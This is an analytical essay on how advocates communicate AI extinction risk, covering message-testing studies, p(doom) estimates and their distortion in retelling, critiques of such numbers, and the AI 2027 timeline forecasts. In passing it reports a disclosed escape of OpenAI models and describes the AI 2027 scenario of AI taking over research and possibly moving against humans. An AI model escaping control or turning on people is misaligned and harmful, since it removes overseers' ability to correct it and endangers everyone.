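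Messages about weapons of mass destruction had middling results, but they beat the ones about existential risk, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Both themes involve death on an enormous scale, so if people simply shut out reminders of death, both should have done badly. The lack of familiar examples therefore looks like a better explanation of extinction's low score. Leading with weapons could backfire, though, because an official who hears how powerful a technology would be in an enemy's hands may decide that his own country needs it first.

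### Measuring willingness to act

Job loss came first in Seismic's test, but its focus groups gave a reason to doubt that leading with it would win a campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and tended to think retraining was up to them.

In its randomised trial of March 2026, Social Change Lab gave 3,467 British adults arguments about 11 harms, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction, and measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The lab points out in ZNetwork that people mention job loss most often without prompting, so the harm that comes to mind first is not necessarily the one that gets people to act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition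 for AI regulation by the end of the study, which is better evidence than a stated intention, although signing takes little effort.

A score of 14 is a position on an index, so it does not mean that 14% of people would act on extinction or that the argument put anyone off. The trial also cannot show whether Seismic was wrong about jobs, because Seismic tested no environmental message and surveyed a different country. Extinction did worst among the harms compared in both studies, and because they used different methods, this is the strongest evidence against leading with it in a mass campaign.

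Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with willingness to act, ahead of fear and anxiety. This is a correlation, and people already inclined to protest may get angry more easily. But it suggests an explanation for the poor results of extinction messages that differs from those in the research on fear. People need someone to blame in order to get angry, such as a data centre owner who wants the town's water, and a typical extinction message describes an accident that nobody intends.

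If that is right, campaigners could still talk about existential risk but focus on the companies that knowingly risk everyone else's lives. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains existential risk to the public, already does this. He told Transformer that AI firms are changing society without anyone's consent. Some people already feel the resentment he hopes to reach. *UK Compass* quotes a former teacher in Lancashire who said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

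Anger is also harder to control than concern. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk online. Transformer argues that an organised movement would give angry people a better outlet, and notes that decades of climate activism did not produce a comparable wave of attacks on oil executives. Advocates can easily slip into violent language themselves. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he had called burning down AI labs a proper reaction to the AI race. He later said he regretted the words.

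Social Change Lab may have a conflict of interest. Manifund lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders, and ZNetwork reports that this fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. The article announcing the result also includes an appeal for foundations to fund more such campaigns. The finding that environmental harm mobilises people best suits both the lab and its funder. It may still be correct, but someone with no stake in it should repeat the trial.

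Any repeat of these studies should also be recent. Both predate OpenAI's disclosure of its models' escape in July 2026, and that news could have changed the rankings, if only by making people angrier at the companies.

### Whether an extinction message can change minds

A message that does worse than others in a comparison can still persuade people who hear it at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligence would threaten humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

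Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered the survey both before and after. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

That makes the change sound bigger than it was. People chose between seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer at all. The people who knew least beforehand moved most:

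| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row covers only two people, so it is very weak evidence about experts in general. In the first row, none of the 15 relative newcomers lowered their estimate after an hour about human extinction. This is modest evidence that ordinary people don't automatically dismiss the subject.

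Kestin and Soares's study is only modest evidence because its participants had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll. The study had no comparison group, and attendees answered the second survey just after hearing Soares, who co-wrote the study, speak. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the true effect was smaller than the surveys suggest. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. They did not measure whether anyone still held the new view a month later or acted on it.

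A larger experiment suggests that how a story is told matters as well as its subject. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about AI harm and rated their concern before and after. Unlike MaxDiff, this design can detect a change in each reader's concern. Every story raised concern, but stories about identifiable people raised it more than stories about statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Campaigners who want to keep talking about extinction could try describing it through a few people instead of eight billion, though readers might not care as much about the victims of a disaster that hasn't happened.

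### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many people who work on AI's present harms object to extinction messages, even persuasive ones, because they think these messages draw attention away from damage that AI is already doing. *Nature* took this position in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)*: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big Bang, Low Bar*, written by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies that people can care about both kinds of risk and about the connections between them.

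Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the objection in three survey experiments with about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, a source of present harm or a benefit, then asked how concerned they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry.

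The distraction argument, then, looks wrong about what the public worries about, at least over the short time that a survey lasts. But people answering a survey can be very concerned about everything at once, while a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation that gives a million dollars to one cause cannot give the same million to another. Merve Hickok's complaint about the neglect of civil rights concerns this kind of scarcity. Testing it would require counting hearings, grants and bills before and after extinction became a political subject, which the Zurich experiments did not do.

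### Votes against data centres

Data centres are the clearest case of a local AI harm that moves voters. In a 2026 Gallup poll reported by ZNetwork, 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their area, compared with 53% who opposed living near a nuclear power plant. Republicans, Democrats and independents all opposed data centres, mostly because of water, energy, land, noise and pollution. Seattle adopted a moratorium after residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails. No protest about superintelligence has shown opposition on a similar scale.

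On the day of the November 2026 midterm elections, voters across the United States decided roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Landes reports this count in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, from tracking cited by the technology site Tom's Hardware.

Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and the strain on infrastructure, so the measures concern where companies may build and who bears the costs. They do not require anyone to test a model before release or stop anyone from training a more powerful one elsewhere. The Sanders and Casar bills were still in committee when Representative Yassamin Ansari called after the election for a pause in advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Landes thinks the backlash gives lawmakers leverage over siting,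 taxes and utilities, but warns against reading it as agreement on rules for frontier AI, the most capable models. That seems right, because a vote prompted by bills or noise is poor evidence of a view on superintelligence.

Older fights over data centres ended the same way. Residents of Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people, helped defeat a huge Meta data centre, which the company abandoned in July 2022. The Netherlands then confined the largest data centres to two sites, a rule about land and electricity. In Uruguay, campaigners objected to the drinking water that a Google data centre would use. According to ZNetwork, Google reduced the project, dropped water cooling and went ahead. The Uruguayan case shows the limit of this route, because a company can meet a complaint about water without changing anything about its AI.

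A company that loses a data centre site in one town can look for another elsewhere, and the towns that refuse are not trying to coordinate with those that might accept. Some campaigners might still argue that every blocked data centre slows the race to build powerful models a little, because training them takes enormous computing power. Blocking data centres could have that effect if enough places refused at once.

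Claims about present harms have sceptics too. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, published by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, claims that data centres are very efficient for the work they do and that public fears about their environmental impact are far worse than the reality. It adds that some businesses blame AI for layoffs caused by overhiring during the pandemic. But an efficient industry can still use a great deal of power in one place. Data centres took 23% of Ireland's electricity in the year before ZNetwork published its article, up from 5% a decade earlier. The point about layoffs is a useful caution for campaigners who switch from extinction to jobs, because legislators can check a claim about last year's layoffs much more easily than a claim about superintelligence.

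### Candour about motives

If a campaigner persuades a legislator to sponsor a bill on children and chatbots, and he later learns that her main worry is extinction, he may feel used and will probably wonder what lies behind her next request. He would likely find out, because her opponents would gladly tell him and the strategy is public. Trippenbach and colleagues published theirs, including the hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to rules against catastrophic ones. Sherman told Transformer that existential risk is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." The movement also starts with little trust. In the same Transformer article, Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, warns that outsiders struggle to judge how far to believe the movement's stated motives, especially when acting on those motives leads to the same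 results as deliberate power-seeking.

Leicht's objection is about results more than honesty. The measures that win popular support, such as moratoriums on data centres, are not always good policy, and a movement that takes up everyone's grievances may stop campaigning on extinction. Similarly, the campaigner in the example told the legislator that the problem is chatbots and children, so she can hardly complain when he fixes only that and moves on. Some people in the AI safety movement go further and argue that leaving extinction out makes policymakers less worried without making them more willing to listen.

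Alex McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks this attitude is a refusal to do politics. He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that turn up will shape the law. If the people worried about extinction stay away from the coalition, their concerns will be left out. He and Leicht disagree about whether a large coalition would advance those concerns or crowd them out. The data-centre votes so far support Leicht's view, but those campaigns mostly did not try to raise frontier AI, so they are not a fair test of a coalition that did.

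A campaigner can honestly lead with a subject that the listener cares about. Many people worry about children and about extinction, and a bill that requires companies to test their models could help with both. She is being dishonest if she hides her main reason for wanting the bill, or exaggerates a harm she privately thinks is minor.

An advocate can open with the present harm and then say that she also fears something much worse from the same companies. The Zurich experiments give some reason to think the second statement wouldn't weaken the first, although they tested separate headlines on the public, not a combined case on legislators. With legislators she might even do better to reverse the order, since ControlAI has won support from many of them while leading with extinction. Either way, the legislator can ask her whether she would still want the bill if it did nothing about extinction,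 and whether she would be satisfied once it passed.

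## Stating a probability and choosing who says it

A legislator who hears that AI could cause human extinction will usually ask how likely it is. People who work in AI often answer with their p(doom), or "probability of doom", which is their personal estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. To use the number, she needs to know which catastrophe the speaker means, by when, and what he assumes companies and governments will do in the meantime.

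### What a p(doom) has to specify

An estimate of AI risk can more than double depending on which outcome it describes. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI (work on making AI systems do what their makers intend), explained in a 2023 post copied on Longterm Wiki that "a really bad outcome" covers several questions. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in those ten years, whether or not people survive, at 46%.

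The period matters just as much. If the danger is the same every year, a probability P over n years corresponds to this annual risk:

annual risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 25% chance of catastrophe within ten years is equivalent to 2.8% a year, while the same 25% spread over the rest of the century is about 0.4% a year.

Speakers omit the conditions of an estimate more often than any other part. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called the underlying risk "pretty high" but is optimistic because he expects humanity to rally as the danger grows, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). An estimate like his already assumes government action, so nobody can fairly use it to argue that such action is unnecessary. To judge a bill, a legislator would want one estimate of the risk if the bill passes and another if it fails, but the best-known public estimates don't come in such pairs.

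| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate, December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | Thirty years |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None given |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |

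Hubinger's estimate is fairly clear, though "over 10%" has no upper limit. Spread evenly over the decade, 10% is about 1.05% a year. That figure is useful for comparing his estimate with others, but it is not his forecast for next year, because he doesn't think the risk is spread evenly. In the fullest version of his post, which appears in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he calls the risk from present models low and says he fears superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement.

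Hinton's range implies a lower annual risk than Hubinger's, although its percentages look higher. He specified a thirty-year period in a BBC radio interview, and 10–20% over thirty years comes to 0.35–0.74% a year. Retellings usually omit the period, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* does when it lists him beside Hubinger and Amodei. Hinton may have become more worried since, because he told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", as Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Amodei's 2025 answer can't be compared with either because it was about things going really badly, which could happen without anyone dying.

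Surveys and forecasting tournaments define their questions better. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one group, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group was asked only about cases where this happened because people failed to control AI, and its median was 10%. A narrower outcome cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so at least some of these answers depended on the wording.

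In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament that gave participants reasons to think hard and argue with each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events over a year or two, was 0.38%. In a follow-up published in 2024, 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics discussed the question for eight weeks and finished almost as far apart as they began, at 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. All these figures predate the AI systems that alarmed Hubinger. Even so, an advocate who quotes him should know that the researchers' median was lower and that the best generalist forecasters gave a lower figure still.

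### How the figures change in retelling

Amodei's 2023 estimate covered both AI systems going wrong and people misusing them, according to CryptoRank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe*. The estimate was for a catastrophe for civilisation, but in June 2025 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* presented it as a chance of extinction. It cited the estimate, along with a similar figure from Elon Musk, and told readers that AI's makers see "a 1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5, chance it wipes away our species".

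Three months later, the chief executive of Axios asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Journalists had to guess what "really, really badly" meant. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* links the number to job losses and security risks in its headline, but to "AI dooming us all" in the article. In TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, the bad outcome includes existential risks, misuse and threats to "societal systems".

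The figure then reached Congress in campaign material. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety Briefing*, a four-page handout that sends readers to ControlAI for more, opens with Anthropic's chief executive estimating a 10–25% chance of "civilizational catastrophe". The range and the outcome match what Amodei said in 2023, which is fairer than taking his vaguer 2025 answer and adding an outcome to it. Amodei also repeated the range in June 2026, for civilisational collapse, according to the summary published with *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). But on the last page Torres attributes the estimate to "the CEOs building these systems", and he names no other chief executive who gave it. If a legislator repeated that attribution at a hearing, any of the other chief executives could correct it.

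Hubinger's number changed faster. He posted it in reply to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned from Anthropic that day and whose own post drew more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Hubinger gave one for the next ten years, so until about 2036. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition to Senate leaders signed by more than 29,000 people, has Hubinger's number in its title and states below it that AI could kill all of humanity "by 2030". Together, these imply a 10% chance by 2030, which neither man claimed. If the yearly risk were constant, 10% over ten years would be only 3–5% by then, depending on whether "by 2030" includes that year.

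Others confused the two men. Briefly's *Shut It Down* calls Hubinger a former researcher, and in a PBS interview transcribed by TPT the presenter seems to credit the 10% to Coxon. The difference matters because a serving head of alignment science risks more by making such a statement than someone who has already left. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* points out that Anthropic has not endorsed any such number. Campaigners can avoid most of these errors by quoting the speaker's own words with the date, and by saying so if the speaker named no outcome or period.

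### The aircraft comparison

Axios asked its readers in 2025, "Would you get on a plane at those odds?" In the 2026 version of the comparison, Boeing's head of safety announces before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This makes the number vivid. American and European rules require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one in a billion per hour of flight. Hubinger's 10%, spread over every hour of a decade, is about 1.2 in a million per hour, or about 1,200 times the aviation limit.

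That ratio is less meaningful than it looks. Engineers support the aviation figure with component tests, failure analysis and decades of flying, while Hubinger's figure is a judgement about machines that nobody has built. The aviation standard also applies to one kind of failure in one aircraft, whereas extinction would affect everyone and could happen only once. Passengers can avoid the risk by not flying, but a country that refuses advanced AI could give up new medicines and would still be at risk if another country built the same system.

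The aircraft comparison correctly places the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which must show that a plane is safe before it carries passengers. People on the ground, who never agreed to take a risk, also have a claim to protection. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes using bridges, drugs and aircraft in this way with British parliamentarians. Her argument doesn't require a p(doom), because regulators would refuse permission to fly to a manufacturer that had no idea how likely a crash was, just as they would to one that said 10%.

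### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case against using these estimates in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They consider three ways of arriving at a probability:

1. Count how often similar events have happened. Insurers do this with car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction, and past extinctions of animals are too different to serve as a reference class.
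2. Calculate it from a tested model, as physicists can for some hazards from space. Nobody has such a model of what superintelligence would do.
3. Ask people for their judgement. Forecasters can show skill on questions that resolve often, but a good record on elections tells us little about rare events that may be decades away.

Because only the third way is available, they regard p(doom) figures as feelings expressed in numbers. They add that a democratic government needs reasons citizens can examine before it restricts what people may do, and that an expert's hunch is not such a reason. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

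An estimate of extinction risk based on a reference class depends almost entirely on which class is chosen, and data can't settle that choice. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI might kill everyone* illustrates the problem. The commenter starts with the typical mammal species, which lasts about a million years and so has a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction in any decade. He lowers this to about one in ten million because humans are hardier than most mammals. Hubinger's figure is a million times higher. The commenter also notes that mammals often die out through competition with other species, and people worried about superintelligence think humans would be in roughly that situation. Anyone who accepts their comparison will find the million-year average irrelevant.

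In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), software engineer Jake Gold argues that most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title assume it is an expert estimate like any other, though no field has a record of predicting such events.

Defenders of stating a probability reply that a legislator can't avoid making an estimate. If she votes against a safety law because the risk is unknowable, she acts as though the risk is too small to justify the cost. Suppose a law would cost the United States $10 billion a year. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the lives of 340 million Americans come to about $4.4 quadrillion. The law would then be worth its cost if it lowered the annual chance of everyone dying by at least one in 440,000. Someone who rejects it on grounds of cost is implicitly claiming that it would lower the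 chance by less than that, and it seems better to state that claim openly than to say only that nobody knows the risk.

The same arithmetic is also the best reason for caution, because with stakes this large, almost any imagined catastrophe would justify almost any law. The case for a law also depends on whether it would lower the risk at all, since a badly designed one might push development to less careful companies or countries.

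Campaigners often quote Amodei's 25% estimate, but he doesn't base his own policy proposals on it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he favours limited rules now and much stronger action only if evidence of concrete danger grows. He adds, in a passage Zvi quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, that he does not mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood". Estimates like his are good evidence that informed people are worried, which is reason enough to hold hearings and fund research, but they are a poor basis for choosing between a licence and a ban, because that choice depends on what each would achieve.

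### How listeners read probabilities

Some advocates avoid the dispute by using words such as "a real chance" instead of a number. People can interpret such words very differently. In 1951, an American intelligence report warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed to the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes researchers as acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of extinction, which could mean anything from one in a billion to 99%.

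David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave volunteers sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. Readers typically took the phrase to mean a much lower probability, even when they had the panel's definitions in front of them. Printing the number beside the words brought their interpretations closer to what the panel meant.

People also misunderstand numerical probabilities when it is unclear what event they refer to. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. New York was the only city where a majority chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three in ten days like tomorrow. Weather forecasts are familiar and people can check them the next day, so listeners will probably misunderstand a p(doom)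 more often.

Fear can also make people less sensitive to probability. In a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, students typically said they would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18. The choices were hypothetical and the groups were small. But if people respond to the risk of extinction as they did to the risk of a shock, a campaigner gains little by quoting 20% instead of 5%, and the higher number is harder to defend.

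Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found in several experiments that giving a numerical range reduced trust in a figure only slightly, while vague verbal warnings about uncertainty reduced it more. An advocate can therefore reasonably tell a legislator, "Surveyed AI researchers gave a median of 5%, and other estimates run from below 1% to far above 10%."

### Borrowed authority

García Martínez, who briefed the parliamentarians for ControlAI, found that if she simply said AI posed an extinction risk, they were likely to ask "How so?", and she had to prove it on her own authority. So she read out the 2023 statement on extinction and handed them the list of signatories, which included Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies. Some remarked that even Bill Gates had signed. The parliamentarians then wanted to know why these people were worried, which was much easier to discuss.

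Ball objects that people give insiders this authority without examining it. He writes that they assume those who make the technology must know best, and that this assumption suits an industry that likes to present its products as the work of geniuses. Building language models does not obviously make anyone good at predicting the fate of civilisation, and the experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament differed from the superforecasters' by a factor of eight. Alignment researchers are also self-selected, since people who think AI is harmless rarely choose that career.

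Another drawback of citing company heads is that a legislator who accepts Amodei or Altman as an authority on the danger may also accept him as an authority on the remedy. The companies' preferred remedies tend to leave the companies in charge. Care2's petitioners want binding law partly because, they say, the industry proposes to regulate itself with evaluators it chooses.

Advocates would do better to cite insiders on what they are placed to know. In the same post as his 10% estimate, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This statement got less attention than the estimate, but it is more useful because it concerns the present and other experts can examine it. It is also awkward for his employer, and listeners tend to trust admissions of that kind. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues, a convicted criminal was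 persuasive when he argued for stronger courts and unpersuasive when he argued for weaker ones.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics accuse the companies of at least three different things, and the evidence bears on each differently.

One charge is that talk of doom attracts investors, because a product that could end the world must be powerful. Hubinger posted weeks before an expected stock market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* argues that ominous warnings have often preceded enormous fundraising. But AI companies raise money so often that almost any statement they make will precede a fundraising round. Markets did not obviously welcome the September warnings either. Lennard (2026), a critic of the companies, acknowledges in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real,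 Existing Harms of AI* that AI shares fell in the days after them.

Resignations count against this charge too. Axios counted at least ten people who had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns by June 2025. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take such shares back, but he didn't know it would. Coxon said his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and claimed, in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. People who give up money are probably sincere, but they can still be wrong, and their sincerity isn't evidence that the executives who stayed are sincere.

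A second charge is that the companies deliberately create the distraction from present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with tobacco firms, which fought regulation by demanding more research into existing harms. He notes that European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023, the Commission's president repeated the extinction statement and, moments later, praised voluntary rules designed by the industry. Although the timing is suggestive, the AI Act that the EU adopted the next year kept its rules on present harms and added duties for the makers of the most powerful models, so any attempt at distraction did not succeed.

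The third charge, regulatory capture, is that big companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. Altman gave it some support in May 2023, when he proposed to the US Senate that a government agency license powerful models. OpenAI's other lobbying fits the charge badly. According to *Time*, the company told European officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems like its own should not count as high-risk. In 2024 it opposed a Californian safety bill that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. A company seeking to burden small rivals should have liked that bill. OpenAI's record looks more like a preference for rules that are distant or easy to comply with, which is closer to the distraction charge.

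Anthropic, by contrast, asked for changes to the Californian bill, got some of them, and then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. In June 2026, days after filing to go public, it called for a possible slowdown. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions critics who accuse the company of "doom marketing". The proposal depended on other companies agreeing and on someone enforcing the deal, so Anthropic gave up little by making it. Supporting a specific bill that binds Anthropic even if it doesn't bind its rivals would be better evidence of good faith, and legislators can ask any company that warns of catastrophe which bill of this kind it would support.

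## Presenting timelines

A legislator who accepts that AI could become dangerous still has to decide whether to act this session or leave the problem to her successors. Her decision depends largely on the timeline, which advocates present in at least five forms.

| Form | Example | What she learns | What she doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single date | "Superintelligence by 2027" | That time is short | How unsure the forecaster is |
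| Range | "A 60% chance by 2030 and 80% by 2035" | How wide the uncertainty is | What evidence would change the estimate |
| Trend line | "AI can do tasks twice as long every four months" | What has happened so far | Whether the trend will continue, and what level is dangerous |
| Scenario | A month-by-month story | How one event could lead to another | How unlikely that exact sequence is |
| Condition | "Require a licence once AI does most of a company's AI research" | What to watch for, and what to do then | How long she has |

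Legislators who disagree about dates can still agree on a condition. But someone has to be able to tell when AI has met it, and AI companies hold much of the evidence. If progress is very fast after that, a law that Congress only then starts drafting will come too late, so the condition has to be in the law beforehand.

### *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain:

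1. In mid-2025, companies sell AI agents that can order food or fill in a spreadsheet, but the agents are unreliable and few people use them.
2. By early 2026, AI is automating much of OpenBrain's coding and speeding up its research.
3. In early 2027, OpenBrain builds an AI that programs better than its best engineers, and China steals it.
4. During the rest of 2027, AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence.
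5. If the AI has goals of its own, it could move against humans as early as 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's account. If it obeys its makers, a small group of technology executives and American officials ends up with most of the power.

Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in the podcast episode *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) that they wrote *AI 2027* because they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through. The detail lets readers point to the step they doubt, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If ten events each had an 80% chance of following the one before, the full sequence would have about an 11% chance of happening.

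The scenario reached politicians quickly. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks, and the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Later that month, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The scenario portrays a race with China, so it may have given Vance a reason not to pause as well as a reason to worry.

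AI 2027 is also a four-hour game for 8 to 14 players, which has been run more than 30 times. Its website lists congressional staffers among past participants. Play begins in April 2027, just after the breakthrough in coding and the Chinese theft, which AI 2027 presents as the last point at which its story is anywhere close to a robust prediction. The game lets staffers practise hard decisions without first agreeing on a date, but it starts from a premise that many experts dispute.

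### Later, then earlier

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the single year Kokotajlo considered most likely for the events it describes. This is easy to confuse with his median, the date by which he thought there was a 50% chance that they would have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and the remaining 43% to later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median falls in 2030, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that the events won't happen in 2027.

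Few people who saw only the title of *AI 2027* could have known that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, or that, according to *Thoughts on AI 2027*, almost nobody involved expected events to move as fast as the story did. Astral Codex Ten explains that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change".

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the two main forecasters' median forecasts for when AI will match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half announced in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

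| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2025 the medians moved later, partly because AI progressed more slowly than in the story and partly because the team corrected mistakes in its model. In 2026 they moved earlier because AI coding improved faster than the forecasters had expected. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes the authors as drifting towards FutureSearch's more cautious forecast during 2025, then quickly moving back. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again.

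Newspapers covered the move to later dates as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, which suggests a delay of about seven years, but Kokotajlo's own median for top-expert AI had moved by about two and a half. Lifland and colleagues complain that several newspapers compared the old most likely year with new medians, and presented Lifland's settings in the forecasting model as Kokotajlo's view. They admit that they hadn't displayed the right figures prominently. In a discussion of their post, they add that they contacted the publications, but only one replied, and it denied any error.

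### Grading the predictions for 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo have checked their AI 2027 scenario against events more carefully than most forecasters do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, combined the results, and concluded that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 stretch to about 32, and the rapid advance that the scenario places in 2027 would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. They expected computing power to grow more slowly in future, so their adjusted dates were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

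Some predictions did much better than others:

- The scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.
- It had a company valued at $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October.
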